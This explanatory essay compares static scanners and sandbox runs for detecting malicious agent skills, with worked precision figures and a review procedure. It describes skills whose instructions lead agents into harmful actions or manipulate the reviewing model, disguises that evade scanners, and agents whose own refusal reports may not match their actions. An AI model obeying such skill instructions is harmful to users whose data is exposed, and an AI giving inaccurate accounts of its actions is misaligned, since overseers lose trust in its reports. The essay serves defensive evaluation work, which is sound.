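Code that nothing calls can still be dangerous. Pandey and colleagues, who found unreferenced setup scripts of this kind, suggest that scanners look specifically for them, because an agent run will never reach them.

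### Agents that refuse

If an agent refuses to carry out a skill's attack, the static warning about the skill was right, but a prediction that this agent would do harm was wrong. Sonnet in Claude Code blocked 56 of *AgentTrap*'s 91 attacks. Warnings about those 56 skills would not be false alarms, because another agent might carry out the attacks.

*AgentTrap* counts an attack as blocked only if the record shows that the agent reached it and then refused, stopped or contained it. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an agent's own report of a refusal doesn't establish what happened, so evaluators should check it against the system calls, network traffic and file changes.

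Refusals can also weaken the correlation between score and harm if the signs that raise a skill's score also make the agent more likely to refuse it. Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check across seven types of code attack. The share of skills that SkillsMetric flagged and the share in which Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the danger have a correlation of 0.89. SkillsMetric flagged 89% of the skills with RSA-encrypted code, and Gemini detected the danger in 48%. For remote scripts, the figures were 28% and 10%.

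With Claude Opus 4.6 the correlation was close to zero (0.05), so this isn't true of every agent. The correlations are also based on only seven types of attack. Even when Claude noticed something wrong, it refused outright in only 11.3% of cases.

A skill can appear safe because of the agent running it. Neither a better scanner nor a longer run with the same agent would remove this cause of disagreement, but running the skill with several agents would at least show how much of its apparent safety comes from the agent.

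### A false alarm or a danger the run missed?

When a scanner flags a skill but the sandbox run shows nothing suspicious, either the scanner raised a false alarm or the run never triggered a real danger.

Sonnet's results in *AgentTrap* show how often a run can miss a real danger. In the plain setup, 42 of the 91 malicious tasks ended in a quiet run. In Claude Code none did, successful attacks rose from 17 to 33, and blocked attacks rose from 30 to 56. A flag on the skill in any of those 42 tasks would have been correct, but an evaluator who ran only the plain setup and treated quiet runs as proof of safety would have counted it as a false positive.

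To separate the two possibilities, the evaluator needs to check whether each run reached the part of the skill that the scanner flagged. Suppose a scanner flags 100 skills and each one gets a single run (the numbers are invented):

| Result of the first run | Skills |
|---|---|
| The skill did something harmful | 5 |
| The flagged action took place and was legitimate | 25 |
| The agent reached the flagged action and refused | 10 |
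| The run never reached what the scanner had flagged | 60 |

At this point the scanner's precision looks like 5%. The evaluator then reads the 60 skills in the last row and finds that 20 are false alarms, containing only quoted attacks or code that nothing can call. For the other 40, the evaluator designs new tasks and supplies the files and accounts that the flagged code needs. In the new runs, 12 skills turn out to be harmful, 18 behave legitimately, and 10 still don't run the flagged code.

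The evaluator now has 17 harmful skills, 63 false alarms and 20 unsettled cases, which are the ten refusals and the ten skills that the runs never reached. The share of flagged skills that can do harm is therefore between 17% and 37%, at least three times the first estimate. Most of the scanner's flags are still false alarms, but the first run missed most of the harmful skills.

The reviewers' labels can also be wrong. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues initially disagreed about nine of the 762 skills they reviewed after sandbox runs, and needed further evidence, such as network traffic records, to settle all nine. Yang and colleagues later re-examined the 157 skills that this study had confirmed as malicious and agreed about only 95. They classified 34 as benign and 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. If they are right, a scanner that passed those 34 skills was correct,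 and the mismatch came from the label.

Inconsistency in the scanner can also produce mismatches. Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times with the same language model, Qwen3.6, on the 129 skills from that group that they had classified as malicious or benign. Its verdict changed at least once on 57% of them. An evaluator should therefore scan the skill again before looking for another cause, because the disagreement may disappear.

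## Using a static score to decide what may run

A marketplace or company can use a static risk score to block skills automatically, to approve them automatically, or to choose which ones to examine first. A score can be good enough for one of these decisions and useless for the other two.

Automatic blocking needs high precision, because each false alarm takes an honest author's skill away from its users. Recall matters less, since a sandbox run or a human reviewer may still catch a harmful skill that scored too low to block.

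Automatic approval should let through very few harmful skills, because nobody plans to look at an approved skill again. False alarms do less damage here, since they only send harmless skills for a further check. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because developers will probably complain if a marketplace wrongly blocks their skills, but attackers won't report that a harmful skill was approved.

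Reviewers need only a useful ranking to choose which skills to examine first. If they have time for 30 skills, the score helps whenever the 30 highest-scoring skills include more that are harmful than 30 random skills would.

The researchers behind *SkillGate* tested Cisco's scanner on 1,500 benign skills and 150 with hand-written attacks, so a randomly chosen skill had a 9.1% chance of being malicious. The scanner grades its findings by severity, and the researchers tried each grade as the warning line (the counts are calculated from the published rates):

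| Lowest severity that counts as a flag | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 123 | 1,297 | 8.7% |
| Low | 72 | 280 | 20% |
| Medium | 71 | 261 | 21% |
| High | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| Critical | 7 | 9 | 44% |

Reviewers who started with the 29 skills graded "high" or above would find malicious ones at nearly four times the rate of reviewers who picked skills at random. But blocking those 29 would stop 10 malicious skills and 19 non-malicious ones, and approving everything else would let 140 malicious skills through. On this collection, the scanner's severity grades could only help reviewers decide what to examine first.

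### Three scanners on 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner alongside two general-purpose tools. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor searches open-source packages for signs of hidden malicious code, and YARA checks files against rules about suspicious text and bytes. The table shows the results on their 140 test skills, 80 malicious and 60 benign. They chose the alert thresholds on the development set.

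| Scanner | Alerts needed for a flag | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean alerts per malicious skill | Mean alerts per benign skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Cisco with a language model | Scanner's own verdict | 0.85 | 0.67 | | |
| YARA | 11 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 60.1 | 105.8 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 6 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 11.7 |

YARA and OSS-Detect-Backdoor both raised more alerts on average for benign skills than for malicious ones. A few benign skills with very many alerts account for much of the difference. OSS-Detect-Backdoor's median is 2 alerts for malicious skills and 1 for benign ones, and YARA's medians are almost equal, at 54.5 and 55. Large skills probably collect more alerts because they contain more text and code to match. A reviewer who checked skills in order of alert count would spend a lot of time on large, harmless ones.

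Adding a language model didn't help Cisco's scanner in this test, but the model was Qwen3:8B, which is small enough to run locally. Yang and colleagues found that a language model greatly improved the same scanner's recall on attacks written in plain language.

The false-positive rate of 55% is uncertain because it comes from 60 skills, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 67%. Some of the skills counted as benign came from a curated public list that the researchers hadn't checked for security, so a few of the apparent false positives may have been correct.

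### Precision when harmful skills are rare

More than half of the skills in that test were malicious, which is far more than on a marketplace. Precision at any other base rate follows from recall and the false-positive rate:

```
precision = base rate × recall
            / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)
```

If 5% of skills were malicious, Cisco's scanner would have a precision of about 8%. At 0.16%, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, a company screening 10,000 skills would have 16 malicious ones. The scanner would flag about 15 of them and 5,490 harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.3%.

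Other scanners have had much lower false-positive rates in their developers' own tests. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) had 95% recall and a 7.1% false-positive rate, and SkillGate had 77% recall and a 1.1% false-positive rate.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default, in Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 8% | 0.3% |
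| Cisco, high and critical only, in *SkillGate* | 7% | 1.3% | 22% | 0.8% |
| Scanner in *Scan Before You Install* | 95% | 7.1% | 41% | 2.1% |
| Scanner in *SkillGate* | 77% | 1.1% | 78% | 10% |

The researchers used different test skills, so the table doesn't rank the scanners. But at a base rate of 0.16%, at least nine out of ten of each scanner's flags would be false alarms.

SkillGate would raise fewer false alarms if it blocked only skills it graded high or critical. It would then block about 3 of the 1,500 benign skills, or 0.2%. Even if recall did not fall, precision would be about 95% where 5% of skills are malicious, but only 38% where 0.16% are. Whether this rule is acceptable could therefore depend on how common malware is in the marketplace.

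Suppose a marketplace wants nine out of ten blocked skills to be harmful and accepts a recall of 50%. If 5% of skills are harmful, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.3%. If 0.16% are harmful, it can be at most 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless skills. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would have to scan about 34,000 harmless skills without a false alarm.

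Existing tests are much smaller. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills and a recall of 92.6%. With only 270 skills, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.4%. At a base rate of 0.16%, precision would then be about 10%. The benign skills were also artificial, and the paper acknowledges that real ones would be a harder test.

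A scanner's published error rates also may not hold for a company's own skills, because rates can change sharply from one collection to another. For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 9,740 skills and trained simple text classifiers on it. When they tested the best classifier on sources it hadn't seen in training, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones. Of the ready-made scanners they tried, those with low false-positive rates missed most of the malicious skills.

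These calculations make automatic approval look safer than it is. If 5% of skills were harmful, about 1% of those that Cisco's scanner passed would be harmful, compared with only about 0.03% if the base rate were 0.16%. The 0.03% is low mainly because harmful skills are rare. The scanner would miss 9% of harmful skills either way, and attackers who can test their skills against a public scanner before publishing could push that share much higher.

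Xiong and Zhang tested approval more directly. Two experienced reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, and flagged any that raised a specific concern deserving human attention. By their standard, an estimated 24% of the skills that none of ClawHub's three scanners had flagged should have been flagged. The pattern scanner flagged only 22% of the skills that the reviewers flagged, and fewer than 5% of the rest.

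The reviewers' standard was much broader than malice, so the 24% estimate is not the share of unflagged skills that are malicious. It also applies only to the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version. But a company that wants someone to consider every such concern can't let these scanners approve skills. Xiong and Zhang suggest checking how accurate signs of powerful capabilities are, then using them to prioritize skills for human review rather than to block skills automatically.

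### What a filter saves and what it misses

A company can use a scanner as a filter and run only the skills it flags. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills regardless of score, so their counts give the price of this shortcut:

| | Threat | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs still needed | 4.8% | 42% |
| Runtime flags found | 11 of 44 (25%) | 978 of 1,686 (58%) |
| Runs per runtime flag among statically flagged skills | 28 | 2.7 |
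| Runs per runtime flag among the other skills | 182 | 5.2 |

For threat, the filter avoids over 95% of the runs but misses three-quarters of the flags that running every skill would find. If one run costs 50 cents (an invented price), finding a threat flag costs about $14 among the statically flagged skills and $91 among the others. Running the others is worthwhile if catching one more threat is worth more than that. But many of the runtime threat flags may be false alarms, and if only one in ten is real, finding a real threat costs about $900. That is still cheap for a company whose agents can reach customer data, but perhaps too much for a hobbyist who uses an agent on a machine with no data on it.

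The filter works poorly for exposure. It still requires 42% of the runs and finds 58% of the flags, while a random selection of the same size would find 42%.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces instead select skills by combinations of capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills had access to both credentials and the network, and 628 combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A reviewer could read either group by hand. The paper doesn't report how many of these skills the runs flagged, so readers can't calculate what this filter would miss.

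Chen and colleagues propose two thresholds. A marketplace would block skills that score 45 or more on SkillsMetric, have a language model review the uncertain ones, and contain whatever gets through by sandboxing it at runtime. They estimate that the language model would need to review only about 2% of skills. At one skill per second, its review of a set of 138,133 skills would take about 46 minutes instead of 38 hours.

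But the plan reduces review work mostly by skipping review for about 98% of skills, so runtime sandboxing has to catch any attack among them. At its usual warning threshold of 25, SkillsMetric missed 38% of the malicious skills in its own test. The blocking threshold of 45 is also doubtful. About 0.3% of the real skills, or roughly 400, reached it, and the highest scorers were mostly legitimate security tools. The plan would work better if those 400 were reviewed first instead of blocked.

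### Reasons to scan first

Speed is the most practical reason to scan. SkillGate averages about 0.8 seconds per file, because two-thirds of files match none of its 530 patterns and skip the language model. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* sends each skill's instructions to a language model and takes a median of 5.3 seconds. Either can check a skill while the user waits for it to install, whereas a sandbox run usually takes minutes.

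A scanner can also cover code that a run never reaches, such as the unreferenced setup scripts that Pandey and colleagues found. But the scanner needs the right check, and their static analysis does not yet have one for such scripts.

Scanning also happens before any code runs, so a marketplace can scan a skill when its author submits it without the risk of executing hostile code. Testing in a sandbox carries that risk, so the tester needs strong isolation and has to keep real credentials out of reach.

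Fast pattern matching works best when it only decides what to examine more closely. SkillGate's patterns alone matched 90% of malicious skills but also 27% of benign ones. Its language model then checked the matching passages, which cut the false-positive rate from 27% to 1.1% but also lowered recall from 90% to 77%. However, 15 of the 150 malicious skills matched no pattern, so they never reached the language model. *Scan Before You Install* reports the same problem in a comparison of scanners, where fixed filters marked some harmful skills as safe before a language model could examine them.

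### Objections and replies

*Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, by the security company CertiK, argues that pattern rules fail as soon as an attacker writes the same action in different code. CertiK thinks language models are better at detecting a mismatch between a skill's behaviour and its description than at finding a dangerous bug in code that looks ordinary. The tests by Ji and colleagues support the point about pattern rules, since most of their disguised skills got past Cisco's scanner.

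One argument for scanning is that many attackers don't disguise their code, and CertiK accepts that scanning catches careless attackers and helps to sort skills for review. These are good reasons to scan as a first step, but not to approve skills automatically, because an attacker needs only one version that passes.

Permiso argues in *Introducing SandyClaw* that pattern scanners and language models don't run the skill, so both miss harm that appears only at runtime. It also points out that a skill's text can manipulate the model that reviews it. The announcement promotes Permiso's own sandbox, in which a customer chooses a model and supplies a test prompt. Permiso says the sandbox observes everything the skill does, but that covers only what the skill does in response to that prompt. When Li and colleagues ran harmful skills without first reading the source to choose a task, they caught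 at most 8% of them.

Snyk, which makes a competing scanner, tested skill-defender, a scanner that searches for patterns. Skill-defender found nothing wrong with a malicious skill that Snyk had written, but rated itself as dangerous, with 20 findings, because its own files list the patterns it searches for. Two skills are too few to estimate an error rate, and Snyk chose an example that makes its competitor look bad. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner also ignored context when it reported an ordinary Python command for preparing a text search as code injection because the command's name contains "compile".

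People may also trust a clean result too much. Cisco warns in the documentation for its *Skill Scanner* that a scan with no findings doesn't mean there is no risk, and that human review remains essential. CertiK argues that marketplaces use scans and warnings in place of real limits on what a skill can do. It wants agents to run skills in a sandbox by default, with separate permissions for each skill. CertiK offers its own skill scanner, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the limits of scanning.

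CertiK acknowledges that users will turn off a sandbox if it requires constant confirmation or stops common skills from working. Scanning takes almost no effort from the user, so it is more likely to stay on. A company can reasonably use both and focus on making the sandbox convenient enough that users leave it on.

### Combining static and runtime evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence helps when a language model makes the final decision. They gave the same system of models four different sets of evidence about the 140 test skills, and measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

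```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Evidence | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Files and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Files and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. "Static findings" here are matches to 58,674 rules from OSS-Detect-Backdoor and public YARA collections. These are general malware rules, a kind that did badly in the benchmark, so a scanner designed for skills might have given the models better evidence.

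Adding these findings to the files almost halved the number of malicious skills caught. Truong-Le and colleagues describe the result as conservative but don't test what caused it. One likely reason is that the rules mostly match suspicious code, while many attacks are in plain-language instructions. The system can use flagged lines to select what it examines, so an irrelevant match may divert it from the harmful sentence. It may then clear the whole skill after classifying the match as harmless.

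The timings fit this explanation. The system took a median of 320 seconds per skill with only the files, 95 with static findings, and 89 with runtime evidence. But the runtime evidence directed the system to actions the agent had taken or refused to take, which are much more likely to be relevant than a match from a general malware rule.

This may also be why static findings helped in combination. A high enough runtime score is sufficient to flag a skill, so an unconvincing rule match is less likely to make the system pass one that showed clear signs of malice when it ran. The matches can then add information about code that the run didn't reach. With both kinds of evidence, the system caught five more malicious skills than with runtime evidence alone, and it missed none that runtime evidence alone had caught. This gain is less certain than the benefit of the runtime evidence. If the static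 findings made no difference and verdicts varied randomly between runs, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

Static findings on their own lowered F1, but they also cut false alarms from 21 to 3, which would triple precision at a base rate of 5%. That is an improvement for blocking skills, although three false alarms among 60 skills are too few to give a reliable rate. Using the findings to approve skills automatically would be unsafe, because the system cleared 52 of the 80 malicious skills.

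Even with both kinds of evidence, precision would be only 35% if 5% of skills were malicious, and less than 2% if 0.16% were. A marketplace that automatically blocked skills based on these verdicts would block more benign skills than malicious ones.

### A procedure for a small organisation

Suppose a company uses 120 skills and has one person who can spend a few days checking them (the numbers are invented).

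She first scans every file in every skill and records the scanner's version and warning threshold. The scanner flags 20 skills. She also treats any skill it couldn't fully examine as flagged. *Scan Before You Install* left out 34 skills in one test because their instructions exceeded 120,000 characters, and an attacker could make a skill that long on purpose. She doesn't count a pending result as a pass either. According to CertiK, ClawHub once let users install skills while VirusTotal's result was still pending.

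She then runs all 20 flagged skills and a random 25 of the other 100. Each of the 45 skills gets two runs with decoy credentials and two control runs without the skill. For the flagged skills, at least one task should lead the agent to the part the scanner flagged. At six minutes per run, the 180 runs take 18 hours of sandbox time, or four and a half hours on four machines.

The results determine what happens to each skill:

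| Scanner | Sandbox run | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Harmful action | Reject the skill |
| Flagged | Flagged action took place and was legitimate | Approve with only the access it needs |
| Flagged | Agent refused, or never reached the flagged part | Hold until someone has read it |
| Not flagged | Harmful action | Reject the skill and run more of the unflagged ones |
| Not flagged | Nothing harmful | Approve with limited access |
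| Not flagged | Not run yet | Allow with limited access and no sensitive data |
| Either | Run failed | Fix the test and run it again |

The random sample is mainly for detecting a bad scanner. If five of the 25 unflagged skills misbehave, about 20 of the 100 probably do, and she should run all the rest. But if none misbehave, she can still only be 95% confident that no more than nine of the other 75 do. She therefore draws another 25 each month from the skills that haven't been run, so that all 100 have been run after four rounds.

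Because both the scan and the sandbox run can miss an attack, the company also restricts what every skill can reach, including those that passed. The agent runs in a container or a separate user account that holds only the current project's files. It can contact only listed services, and its access tokens expire quickly and allow only the actions the task needs. If the agent software can't set permissions for each skill, the company can run skills that need sensitive access in a separate session.

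Finally, she saves a fingerprint of every file (a short code that changes if the file does) and fixes the version of each dependency. When a file or dependency changes, she rescans the skill and runs it again before anyone uses the new version. She also repeats the runs when the company switches agents or models. For skills that read instructions from a web page, she keeps a reviewed copy and blocks the live page.

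The skill that uploads weekly reports would probably be one of the 20 flagged. In the sandbox, it sends the report and the decoy token to the company's reporting service, so she approves it. She gives it a token that can only submit reports and lets its session contact only that service. If an update changes `DESTINATION` to an attacker's address, a tool like SkillsMetric would give the new version the same score as the old one. The changed fingerprint would still trigger a new run, which should show the report going to an unfamiliar server. If someone installed the update without waiting for that run, the network rule would block the upload.
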